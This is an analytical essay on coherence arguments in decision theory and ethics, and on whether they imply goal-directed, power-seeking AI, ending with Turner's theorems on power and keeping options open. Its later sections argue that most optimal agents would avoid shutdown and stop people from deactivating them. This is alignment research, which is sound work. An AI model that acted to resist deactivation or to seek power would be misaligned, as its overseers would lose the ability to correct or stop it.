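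A list of choices is not enough to apply any of these limits. Sen (1993) made a stronger claim in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calling the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused" because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Two of his examples show why. A guest offered a small, medium or large slice of cake takes the medium one, but takes the small one when there is no large slice. This breaks the contraction property, the rule that an option picked from a set should also be picked from any subset that contains it. She is being polite by leaving the largest slice for someone else. In the other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she has learned something about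 her host from the extra option. A person choosing at random could make exactly the same choices as either of them.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008), Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura try to account for politeness while still requiring consistency. They make rationality conditional on a norm by first stating which options the norm forbids on each menu, then asking whether the person chooses consistently among the rest. Baccelli and Mongin restate the contraction property in these terms and point out that Sen's guest satisfies it trivially, because when there are two slices, politeness forbids her the medium one and the property doesn't apply.

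The revised rule does apply to other menus. Suppose there are four slices, and the guest takes the second largest. Someone then removes the smallest slice and lets her choose again. Politeness still permits the slice she took, and everything else it now permits was also available before, so she should take the same one. If she takes a smaller slice, she has broken the revised rule. We can catch this inconsistency because we stated the norm before seeing what she chose, whereas if we could invent a new norm after each choice, we could excuse any choice she made.

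### Rewriting morality as maximising

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about theories of right and wrong. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus pain, and so permits killing an innocent person if enough people benefit. Philosophers consequentialise a rival theory by keeping the consequentialist rule and changing the ranking of outcomes until the rule gives the same verdicts as the rival.

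*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes a recipe that Dreier published in 1993, which is to take the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence. An outcome must therefore include everything that would be true if the person performed the act, including the act itself.

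The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he shouldn't break it, but a ranking that counts broken promises ranks one broken promise above two. Consequentialisers therefore let the ranking vary from person to person, so that Abe's own broken promise counts for more in his ranking than Bert's and Carl's do. This may not be enough, because if breaking a promise today would stop Abe from breaking two next year, his ranking would still favour breaking it. To match the common view, the ranking has to give special weight to what Abe does now.

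A more general method, which avoids such adjustments, is to rank the outcome of every act that the rival theory permits above the outcome of every available act that it forbids. This ranking matches the theory in each case by copying its verdicts, as long as the theory's comparisons between acts don't form a cycle.

Consequentialisers disagree about why this is worth doing. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible moral theory can take consequentialist form. He wants to keep an idea he finds attractive in consequentialism, that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome you have most reason to want, without utilitarianism's ugly implications. Dreier argued that if two theories agree about every possible case, they are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius is 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He concluded that the distinction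 between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. Seth Lazar puts his theory in the form of a ranking so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when people are unsure what their acts will lead to.

Portmore and Dreier can't both be right about the value of the exercise, because Portmore needs the rewritten theory to improve on the original and Dreier needs it to change nothing. Portmore faces the further difficulty that theories can be rewritten in non-consequentialist forms too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can just as easily "Kantianise" utilitarianism, by holding that right acts are those that respect humanity and that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Being able to state a theory in a given form is therefore weak evidence that the form captures what the theory is about.

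### Theories that resist

Campbell Brown denied that consequentialism is empty, because some moral theories cannot be put in consequentialist form. He represents a moral theory as a function that selects the permitted options from any menu, where each option is a complete possible world. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the permitted options are always the menu's top-ranked ones. He proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions: it permits the same options to everyone who faces the same menu; it always permits something; and if it permits x and forbids y on one menu, it never permits y on a menu that includes x.

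Theories that give each person special responsibility for their own promises fail the first condition, which is why Abe needed his own ranking. Brown argues that such theories give each person a different thing to maximise instead of one common good.

His example of a theory that fails the third condition permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the theory permits 100 and forbids 80. If the third option is worth 60 instead, the threshold falls to 80, and the theory permits both 100 and 80. A consequentialist ranking would have to put 100 above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

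Maurice's method would avoid this conflict. If the option worth 80 is a different outcome when 120 was available, the two cases share fewer outcomes and no longer conflict. Brown rules this out by assuming that any finite set of worlds can form a menu, so the same world can appear on many menus. He admits that this assumption is unrealistic and that restricting the possible menus might give consequentialisers another way to avoid the conflict. His first and third conditions therefore depend on limiting how finely we describe worlds.

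The second condition is firmer. Some theories imply moral dilemmas, in which everything a person can do is wrong. An absolute ban on violating rights does this if people sometimes can't avoid violating one right or another. A complete ranking of finitely many options has at least one at the top, however finely we divide the outcomes, so it always permits something. Consequentialisers can reply that a theory with dilemmas isn't plausible. They can also let the ranking be incomplete, so that in some choices no option is at least as good as all the others. Brown answers that an option is still one of the best if no other is better, and that consequentialism has to permit it. Even if he is right, this limit doesn't make claims about behaviour less trivial, because an agent always does something, even if it only stands still, whereas a moral theory can forbid every option.

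A ranking of outcomes is also not enough to give a utility function. Suppose a theory treats killing an innocent person as worse than any amount of lesser harm. We can rank outcomes that way, but the ranking violates the continuity axiom, which requires that a small enough chance of killing be worth taking for some ordinary benefit. A large enough finite penalty for killing would lead to the same choices on any finite list of gambles, but no finite penalty would work for every gamble. The ranking itself would be hard to follow, because many ordinary acts carry some tiny chance of killing someone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory observes.

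Paul Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, objects to the whole enterprise for a different reason. He thinks that Aristotelian and Kantian theories are mainly about which reasons are good reasons to act, and that a list of right and wrong acts leaves this out. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee out of pure self-interest. For a consequentialist, the gangster and a virtuous customer who pays have both done the right thing, and their reasons are a separate matter. A ranking of outcomes can reproduce the verdict that they should pay without showing that Kant or Aristotle was a consequentialist.

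Outcomes could also include motives, so that paying out of honesty ranks above paying out of selfishness. But Hurley distinguishes wanting to keep a promise from wanting it to be the case that one keeps it. Someone with the first desire looks for good reasons to act, while someone with the second has reason to cultivate whatever motives will lead them to keep the promise, even bad ones.

He also suspects that consequentialism gets its appeal from a confusion between two claims. The first, that you may always do the best thing you can do, is hard to deny but common to nearly all moral theories. The second, that you may always bring about the best outcome, is distinctively consequentialist, and anyone who thinks that promises bind even when breaking them would do more good will reject it. Hurley's objections are a serious problem for Dreier's claim that the original and the rewritten theory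 are the same, because theories that give the same verdict on every act can still give different reasons for it. The objections matter much less to Lazar, who only needs the ranking to give the right verdicts.

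## What coherence arguments prove when outcomes are whole histories

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory will accept losses it could have avoided. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of someone with circular preferences among slices of pizza, who pays a penny to swap slices and ends up with the one they started with. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the original slice and the penny would have been strictly better. A trader who profits from such preferences is running a money pump.

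### From avoiding losses to seeking power

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, reconstructed the argument that leads from such losses to dangerous AI. In condensed form, it runs:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will, in at least some situations, make choices that are worse by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid such choices, because its makers, its own efforts and competition will have improved its decisions.
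3. So advanced AI will maximise expected utility, at least roughly.
4. To maximise expected utility is to pursue a goal.
5. Very capable agents that pursue goals are dangerous if their goals differ from ours.

Instrumental convergence supports the fifth step. In the same form, the triviality objection runs:

1. Every sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function over action-observation histories.
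2. So "it maximises expected utility" rules out no behaviour.
3. Some behaviour, such as aimless twitching, pursues no goal and threatens nobody.
4. So maximising expected utility is not the same as pursuing a goal.

This contradicts the fourth step of Grace's reconstruction but none of the others. A defender could keep that step by defining "maximising expected utility" as maximising a utility function over fairly simple features of the world. But then the third step no longer follows, because an agent can avoid losses by its own standards whatever those standards are about.

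Rohin Shah illustrated the gap with a universe without chance, where an advanced AI can predict exactly what will happen. He argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous there too. But the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has almost no content in such a universe, because most of its axioms concern probabilities. The remaining requirement is that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C must also choose A over C. Shah doubted that anyone could derive a catastrophe from that.

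He suggested treating the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the agent's choices are transitive, a single ranking of the ten describes them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers describe its choices among them. The danger depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, which the theorem does not determine.

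Yudkowsky may never have held the argument in this form. Shah noticed that in one talk Yudkowsky said the AI was programmed to have "objects of concern". This assumes from the start that the AI cares about something, though a listener could easily miss it. Yudkowsky also didn't treat the second step as certain, and gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimisation. Still, Shah said he used to hear people reason "pretty frequently" from superintelligence to the axioms, and from the axioms to catastrophe.

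### A round trip for $150

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo examined the argument using the example of an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

Suppose first that the outcomes are places, and that losing $50 costs the agent c units of utility, where c is greater than zero. If each trip is worth its price, then

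u(San Jose) − c ≥ u(San Francisco),
u(Berkeley) − c ≥ u(San Jose),
u(San Francisco) − c ≥ u(Berkeley).

Adding the three lines together cancels the cities and leaves −3c ≥ 0, which is impossible. No utility function over places fits these choices.

If the outcomes are journeys, the agent can value a complete tour at $200 and an incomplete one at nothing. The tour then leaves it $50 better off than staying at home, and it has a reason to continue at every stop. In San Jose, for example, it has already spent $50, and spending another $100 gets it the full $200. The agent is therefore coherent. Grace jokes that an airline could otherwise boast of having money-pumped everyone who flies to Paris and then pays to fly home.

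The tour repairs the agent's preferences in the way that Maurice's two kinds of staying at home repaired his. Since Yudkowsky offers circular trips as examples of incoherence, Ngo infers that he can't have meant preferences over whole journeys. (Yudkowsky's later reply, that reinforcement learning would weed out a taste for going in circles, is a claim about training.)

Even the calculation with places assumes that c is positive. The axioms don't require an agent to like money, and an agent that liked getting poorer could keep travelling in a circle without contradiction. To show that the traveller is incoherent, we must already know that it cares about where it is and what it owns, and not about how it got there.

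### World-states and world-trajectories

Ngo points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences between lotteries it will never face, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction is about what people will see an agent do over time. Applying the axioms to observed behaviour therefore requires a further definition, and Ngo tries two possible ones.

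In his first definition, outcomes are world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at an instant. Each state has a fixed utility u, and the full value V of being in a state also counts what the agent can do from there:

V(state) = u(state) + the highest expected V of the next state that any available action offers.

An agent's behaviour is coherent if, for some such u, it has always taken an action with the highest expected value. Past events matter only as evidence about the present or the future. An agent that paid to go round in a circle when it could have stayed in San Francisco for free fails this test.

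In the second definition, outcomes are world-trajectories, the ways the universe could unfold from beginning to end. No observed choices can then be incoherent, for the reason Shah gave. Ngo knew of no coherence theorem that requires utility to depend on states instead of trajectories, and no compelling independent argument that advanced AI systems will care only about states.

He also thinks the first definition excludes sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot of the world can't establish whether she has succeeded, because evidence about earlier readers may be lost or forged by the final year. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely believing he had played the rest. Moral rules against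 lying or breaking promises often concern trajectories too. So do limits on the time and resources an AI service may use, as in the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal for building AI out of bounded services.

A physicist might object that the laws of nature are reversible, so the exact state of the universe in the thousandth year contains the whole history of the book. Ngo replies that forecasts about AI shouldn't depend on such fine details of physics. If they did, utility functions over states could encode any history, so the first definition would be as trivial as the second.

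The first definition has that problem anyway, because nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, it is slightly older and remembers the trip. Its three choices were therefore between different sets of states, and some utility function over those states fits all of them. A utility function can also fit someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Accepting the second offer leads to a state in which they have an ice cream and remember refusing one, and no axiom forbids them from caring a lot about that memory. In everyday life we ignore such differences, so we would say the person had changed their mind or was being inconsistent.

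In a revised version of the essay, Ngo added that an agent's beliefs can also rationalise its behaviour. We usually can't observe a system's beliefs directly. If we may attribute any beliefs to the traveller, we can suppose it expected a prize at each stop. Ruling this out requires some notion of reasonable beliefs, and there is no agreed definition.

One reader proposed to save Yudkowsky's claim by grouping trajectories together whenever no optimisation process in our world is likely to care about the difference. If a robot twitches in some random sequence, its trajectory falls into the same group as many others in which it twitches differently, so a utility function over groups can't single out the actual sequence. But the function can still assign 1 to that group and 0 to everything else, which makes every trajectory in the group optimal, including the robot's. Deciding which differences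 an optimisation process is likely to care about also requires facts about the goals that exist in our world. Ngo answered that if the argument relies on such facts, coherence adds little to it.

He advised giving up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later wrote that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad point. That point doesn't depend on the definitions, because it requires only that the theorems leave the choice of outcomes open.

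### When a maximiser is the best model

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's reasoning but thought it missed a connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he proposed that a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is usually far quicker to ask what you would play if you were trying to win.

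The twitching robot fails this test. A short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts its behaviour well. Another program could model the whole world and pick whichever action maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the consequences of the robot's actual twitches. That program would be much longer and no more accurate, and writing its utility function would require already knowing the twitches. Fernandez compares explaining the twitches this way to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

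He then argued that most systems best modelled as maximisers will pursue convergent instrumental goals. If you know a system's utility function better than you know its habits, you predict its behaviour by imagining what you would do with the same goal, and you would often want to survive and have more computing power.

Shah replied that this proves too much. Many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than that it is trying to do something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another reader answered that a mouse is clearly goal-directed but not dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser the best model describes. This explains why the mouse, and probably the laptop, isn't dangerous, but it means that goal-directedness alone is no longer enough to indicate danger.

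Fernandez's test also has a practical problem. To find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, its designers would have to work out how it behaves or study its structure closely. By then they could investigate directly whether it will deceive them. Nor does the test restore the fourth step of the original argument, because "some utility function fits this system" is a much weaker claim than "a utility function is the best way to predict this system". Fernandez believed that most systems more intelligent than their observers would meet the stronger condition, but he left the argument for later. Shah was content with these conclusions, since he already wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directedness.

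### Pressure to become coherent

Grace replies to Shah that even if coherence makes no behaviour impossible, it could make some behaviour more likely, which is enough for forecasting. She also argues that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs, so an agent is not coherent merely because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does.

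She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will let the other choose. The two cars look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off, while the contented couple will probably stay.

Her AI example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week and then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes. It then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If Assistant-Bot has separate internal preferences for gym access and for money, and their relative strength changes from one comparison to the next, then it has a reason to change, because it is giving up money it values for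 nothing. This is so even though someone could also describe it as wanting exactly this sequence of purchases.

Grace suggests such pressure could work through the agent's own efforts to reform, through its designers, or through competition with more coherent agents. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical case without self-awareness, a population of replicators with randomly assigned reflexes. Some of them turn one situation into another, then into a third, then back into the first. These replicators use effort to end where they began, so we would expect rivals without the loop to leave more copies.

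Grace guesses that an incoherent agent that reforms will usually become a less conflicted version of itself. If it trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it would more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less effort working against itself, and so push the world more forcefully in some direction. Coherence would therefore tend to make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, even though an agent that merely twitches can also be mathematically coherent.

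She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. In a later summary for AI Impacts, she wrote that to reform itself, an agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, expect losses large enough to bother about, respond by wanting to be coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent might instead conclude that losing money is fine, since it approved of every trade. A reader of her original post suggested that an agent could also adopt a simple fix against one particular money pump and leave the rest of its preferences alone.

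Grace gives the example of an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. This agent is already coherent, so it has no internal pressure to change. Its owner might object if they refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, but that pressure comes from the owner's preferences. Coherence makes an agent's preferences consistent with each other, but it doesn't replace preferences about days, actions or histories with preferences about results. Grace's prediction therefore depends on AI systems starting out with preferences about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, as she thinks they probably will.

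In the comments on the AI Impacts post, Shah said he didn't object to most of this. He agreed that coherence arguments have force if an agent already cares about fairly simple things. His objection was only that intelligence alone doesn't show that an agent cares about anything. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, which means being drawn towards some outcomes at least sometimes, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might move an agent from weak goals to strong ones, but that leaves open whether an intelligent agent would have weak goals in the first place. Shah thought superintelligent systems probably would care about things, but he didn't find it obvious. He doubted, for instance, that "caring about things" accurately described GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before.

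Ngo's complaint was more basic. Grace had appealed to preferences inside the agent, but in a footnote she suggested identifying them by whether they tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, which again defines them by behaviour. He compared utility to the health points in a computer game. One could prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with health, but nobody knows how many a real person has. Another commenter replied that a theorem showing that doctors should assign health points when deciding whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that decision, but he didn't think it would help anyone build an artificial liver, and he thought designing an AI system from theorems about utility was a similar mistake.

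The parked cars show that Grace can be right that internal conflict can predict a change in behaviour, even if she has no complete theory of preferences. But she needs some way to recognise such conflict in an AI system. Without one, we can only guess whether a given system is under this pressure and how strong the pressure is.

### When only the final state has value

In Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, only the final state has value, and the theorem requires no knowledge of the agent's internals. An example from the discussion below the theorem illustrates the proof. A building has a front door and a side door, and from either door the agent can walk to room A or room B. Its policy is to go to A if it came through the front door and to B if it came through the side door. Let a and b be the values of ending up in A and B. If the policy is optimal, the choice at the front door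 implies a ≥ b, and the choice at the side door implies b ≥ a. So a = b, and it doesn't matter which room the agent goes to.

To extend this to longer tasks, Wentworth works backwards from the end. The value of a state at any earlier time is the value of the best state reachable from it at the next step:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t+1) among the states S′ reachable from S.

Suppose the two rooms now have exits, and the policy goes from A to a garden and from B to a cellar. Its choices at the doors still imply V(A) = V(B). Since the policy is optimal, V(A) is the value of the garden and V(B) is the value of the cellar, so those must be equal too. Every conflict between choices produces an equation like this. If the equations link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. If they leave the states in two or more separate groups, some ranking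 of the groups makes the policy optimal. The theorem identifies exactly which policies are optimal only for trivial goals about the final state.

The proof doesn't depend on anyone offering the agent a trade, so it avoids the objection that real agents rarely meet anyone running a money pump. Even if each of the agent's choices at the doors is only within a small amount ε of the best available, the same reasoning shows that a and b differ by at most ε. Uncertainty is a more serious problem, because the backward calculation no longer makes sense when the agent can't see what state it is in. Wentworth leaves that case open.

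The constraint also disappears if the final state records the past. Suppose a guest book in each room shows which door the agent used. There are now four final states instead of two. A utility function that gives 1 to "room A, front door" and "room B, side door", and 0 to the other two, makes the policy optimal. The two routes to room A now end in different states, so the agent never faces the same choice twice.

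Another reader noted that the theorem is always trivial if the agent starts from a single point and no two paths ever meet. Ngo's remark that nobody returns to the same state suggests that the real world, described in full detail, is like this. The reader answered that, as far as anyone can measure, many paths do lead to the same result. An agent that cares only about what a ledger contains in 2050 can do as it likes for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody can alter the ledger, the reader would say that the agent cares about the trajectory itself and the ledger merely records it.

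That distinction seems right, but it doesn't come from the theorem. One commenter complained that the theorem also assumes much of what coherence theorems are supposed to establish. Those theorems usually derive a utility function from preferences, whereas Wentworth starts with values over final states and asks which policies could be optimal.

Economists use the same method when they decide in advance what a consumer is choosing between. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies it to AI models using Afriat's theorem, which shows that choices of goods on a limited budget are consistent with maximising a utility function if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference.

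Suppose a model has $4 to spend each day. On Monday, bread costs $2 and milk costs $1, and it buys two loaves. On Tuesday, the prices are reversed, and it buys two bottles of milk. Each time, the other purchase would have cost only $2. Assuming the model prefers more to less, its choices show that it prefers the loaves to the bottles and also the bottles to the loaves, which violates the axiom. If we counted Monday's loaves and Tuesday's loaves as different goods, there would be no violation.

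*Revealed Rationality* proposes using such violations as a training signal, so that a model becomes consistent without its designers specifying its utility function. People can test and train for consistency over chosen outcomes, but a model that satisfies the axioms perfectly might still have a terrible utility function. The proposal therefore keeps other training signals.

### Do incoherent agents have to lose anything?

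All these replies grant the first step of the argument, that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is open to avoidable losses. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that any theorem shows this. According to Arbital's introductory page *Coherence theorems*, such theorems show, broadly, that an agent must be executing dominated strategies if no consistent preference ordering fits its behaviour. Thornley went through the usually cited results and argued that none supports such a claim about expected utility.

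| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Four axioms on preferences are equivalent to maximising expected utility | It doesn't mention avoidable losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | It doesn't mention avoidable losses |
| Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Another equivalence of this type | It doesn't mention avoidable losses |
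| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

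Thornley focused on completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. An agent with such gaps can't be an expected utility maximiser over these prizes, since a utility function gives each prize a number and any two numbers can be compared.

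An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money through trades, but it doesn't have to. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, and someone offers to swap them for the album. It has no preference, so it might accept. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, again without a preference, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This rule protects it from every money pump against incomplete preferences, and never makes it act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

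The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they also fail for an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who he says overlooked completeness when claiming to derive expected utility maximisation from the absence of exploitable weaknesses.

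Shah objected that theorems always have assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose that for every pair of possible worlds, an agent would pay some fixed amount to move from one to the other, where a negative amount means that someone would have to pay the agent. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Otherwise someone could profit by leading it round the circle, as in the $150 round trip. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out circles of this kind and falls well short of establishing expected utility.

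Shah's theorem also doesn't apply to the traveller, because of what it assumes. It assumes that the agent has a price for every pair, which builds in completeness, and that the price doesn't depend on when the offer comes or what happened before. An agent that values a complete tour will pay to leave Berkeley for San Francisco if it started the day in San Francisco, and perhaps not otherwise, so it has no fixed price for that leg.

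Shah eventually agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he found the definition odd and thought he had already made the important criticism more plainly by arguing that intelligence doesn't imply having preferences. Their objections apply to different descriptions of an agent. Thornley's agent can avoid dominated strategies without being an expected utility maximiser if outcomes are prizes. But if outcomes are whole histories, its rule for the two swaps is just another policy, and Shah's construction gives a utility function which that policy maximises. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but for reasons other than coherence theorems.

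## When most utility functions favour keeping options open, and when they do not

Shah's construction gives every policy a utility function that it maximises, but that function could be very unusual. If nearly all other utility functions make it best to stay switched on, an agent whose utility function is unknown will probably stay switched on. In 2021 Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, showed that whether most utility functions favour keeping options open depends on what they score. Almost all utility functions over observation histories can favour it, while those over action-observation histories split evenly between favouring it and not.

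### Shuffling utilities among outcomes

To define "most", Turner takes one utility function and reassigns its values among the outcomes in every possible way. The resulting functions form an orbit. If the three final screens in the switch example have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the orbit has six members.

| Utility of blank | Utility of 0 | Utility of 1 | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | off |
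| 2 | 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | on |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | on |

"On" is best for four of the six. Any other three different numbers would give the same result, because only the position of the highest one matters. Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a result that holds in every orbit holds whatever numbers we start from. Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters. By their definition, most functions favour "on" over "off" if "on" gets at least as many votes as "off" in every orbit. They count each member once, but acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice.

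Actions can tie when outcomes have equal utility. With utilities of 1, 1 and 0, the orbit has only three members. "On" is optimal for all three, and "off" is equally good for two of them. To allow for such ties, Turner usually states that one action is at least as good as another for a certain share of the orbit.

Listing every shuffle soon becomes impossible, so the proofs use swaps instead. If a function makes the blank screen strictly best, swapping the utilities of "blank" and "0" makes 0 strictly best, and swapping those of "blank" and "1" makes 1 strictly best. Each vote for "off" therefore comes with two different votes for "on". We never count a vote for "on" twice, because repeating a swap undoes it and leads back to a single vote for "off". So "on" gets at least twice as many votes as "off".

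Turner calls the general version a scaling law. If the options that follow one action contain n separate copies of the options that follow another, the first action is at least as good for at least n/(n+1) of every orbit. Suppose one action gives access to 51 final states and another to 2. The 51 states contain 25 complete copies of the 2, and the law ignores the remaining state, so the guaranteed share is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the true minimum is 51/53. When the agent can reach each outcome with certainty and no two outcomes tie, we can calculate the share without counting copies. Each of the 53 outcomes has the highest utility equally often across an orbit, so the share is exactly 51/53.

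### Power, and where agents settle

At NeurIPS 2021, Turner and colleagues presented theorems of this kind for Markov decision processes. In such a process, the agent sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The reward in these theorems depends on the state.

Each policy has a list of how much time the agent would spend in each state, with later steps counting for less, and the agent's "options" are the lists available to it. A policy's total reward is the time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward, added up over all states. Swapping the rewards of two states therefore changes the total in the same way as swapping their entries in the list. If the lists available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then, given some conditions on how the states connect, at least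 as many members of each orbit make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent gets whatever it does. The discounts on later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor at the front turns a total into an average per step. The overall average is taken over a chosen distribution of reward functions.

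Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

Under this definition, most agents can give up power without contradicting the result, though it is easy to misread it as saying that agents hoard power. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can wait there forever or walk into one of four dead ends and stay there. If it cares only about its average reward in the long run, it has five places to settle. The crossroads has a power of 5/6, the average of the highest of five random numbers, and each dead end has a power of 1/2. Yet the best place is a dead end for four fifths of reward functions,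 so most agents will give up their power at once. Turner replied to a critic's similar example that the theorems get it right, because they predict that agents end up in the larger set of places. An optimal agent already knows which place it wants, so open options are useful to it only for getting there.

A similar confusion arose over the paper's example of a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so reduces the available options. The critic objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, a matching one favours a broken vase. Turner replied that he had meant only that most agents won't break it *immediately*. If the robot cares only about the vase's final condition, waiting is never worse, because the robot can still break the vase later, and under half of the reward functions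 it eventually does.

An action that leads to a state with more power can be optimal for fewer reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal for two thirds. This can happen because power is an average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it. The share of reward functions for which an action is optimal depends on how often it leads to the best outcome, however small the margin.

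The result about shutdown is firmer. Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximise average reward tend not to settle in any given state if they have several to choose from. This is also true of a robot in the middle of a room. It will probably prefer to settle in some other spot, but it may well pass through the middle on its way there. A shutdown state differs because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that wants to end up anywhere else must never enter it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost gets stuck on a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other places to settle. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. The proof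 relies on shutdown being one state among many where the agent could end up, not on shutdown being bad for the agent.

### Caring about everything on the screen

Turner had expected the theorems to be hard to extend beyond Markov decision processes. In August 2021 he reported that it was easy, because the theorems don't depend on such processes. They apply to any agent that maximises expected utility by choosing among finitely many lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, and those outcomes can be histories.

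The switch example has five observation histories. If their utilities all differ, there are 120 ways to assign them to the histories. In 24 of these, the history of three blank screens has the highest utility, so "off" is best. In the other 96, one of the four histories that follow "on" has the highest utility, so "on" is best. So 4/5 of utility functions over observation histories favour "on", compared with 2/3 of those over final screens.

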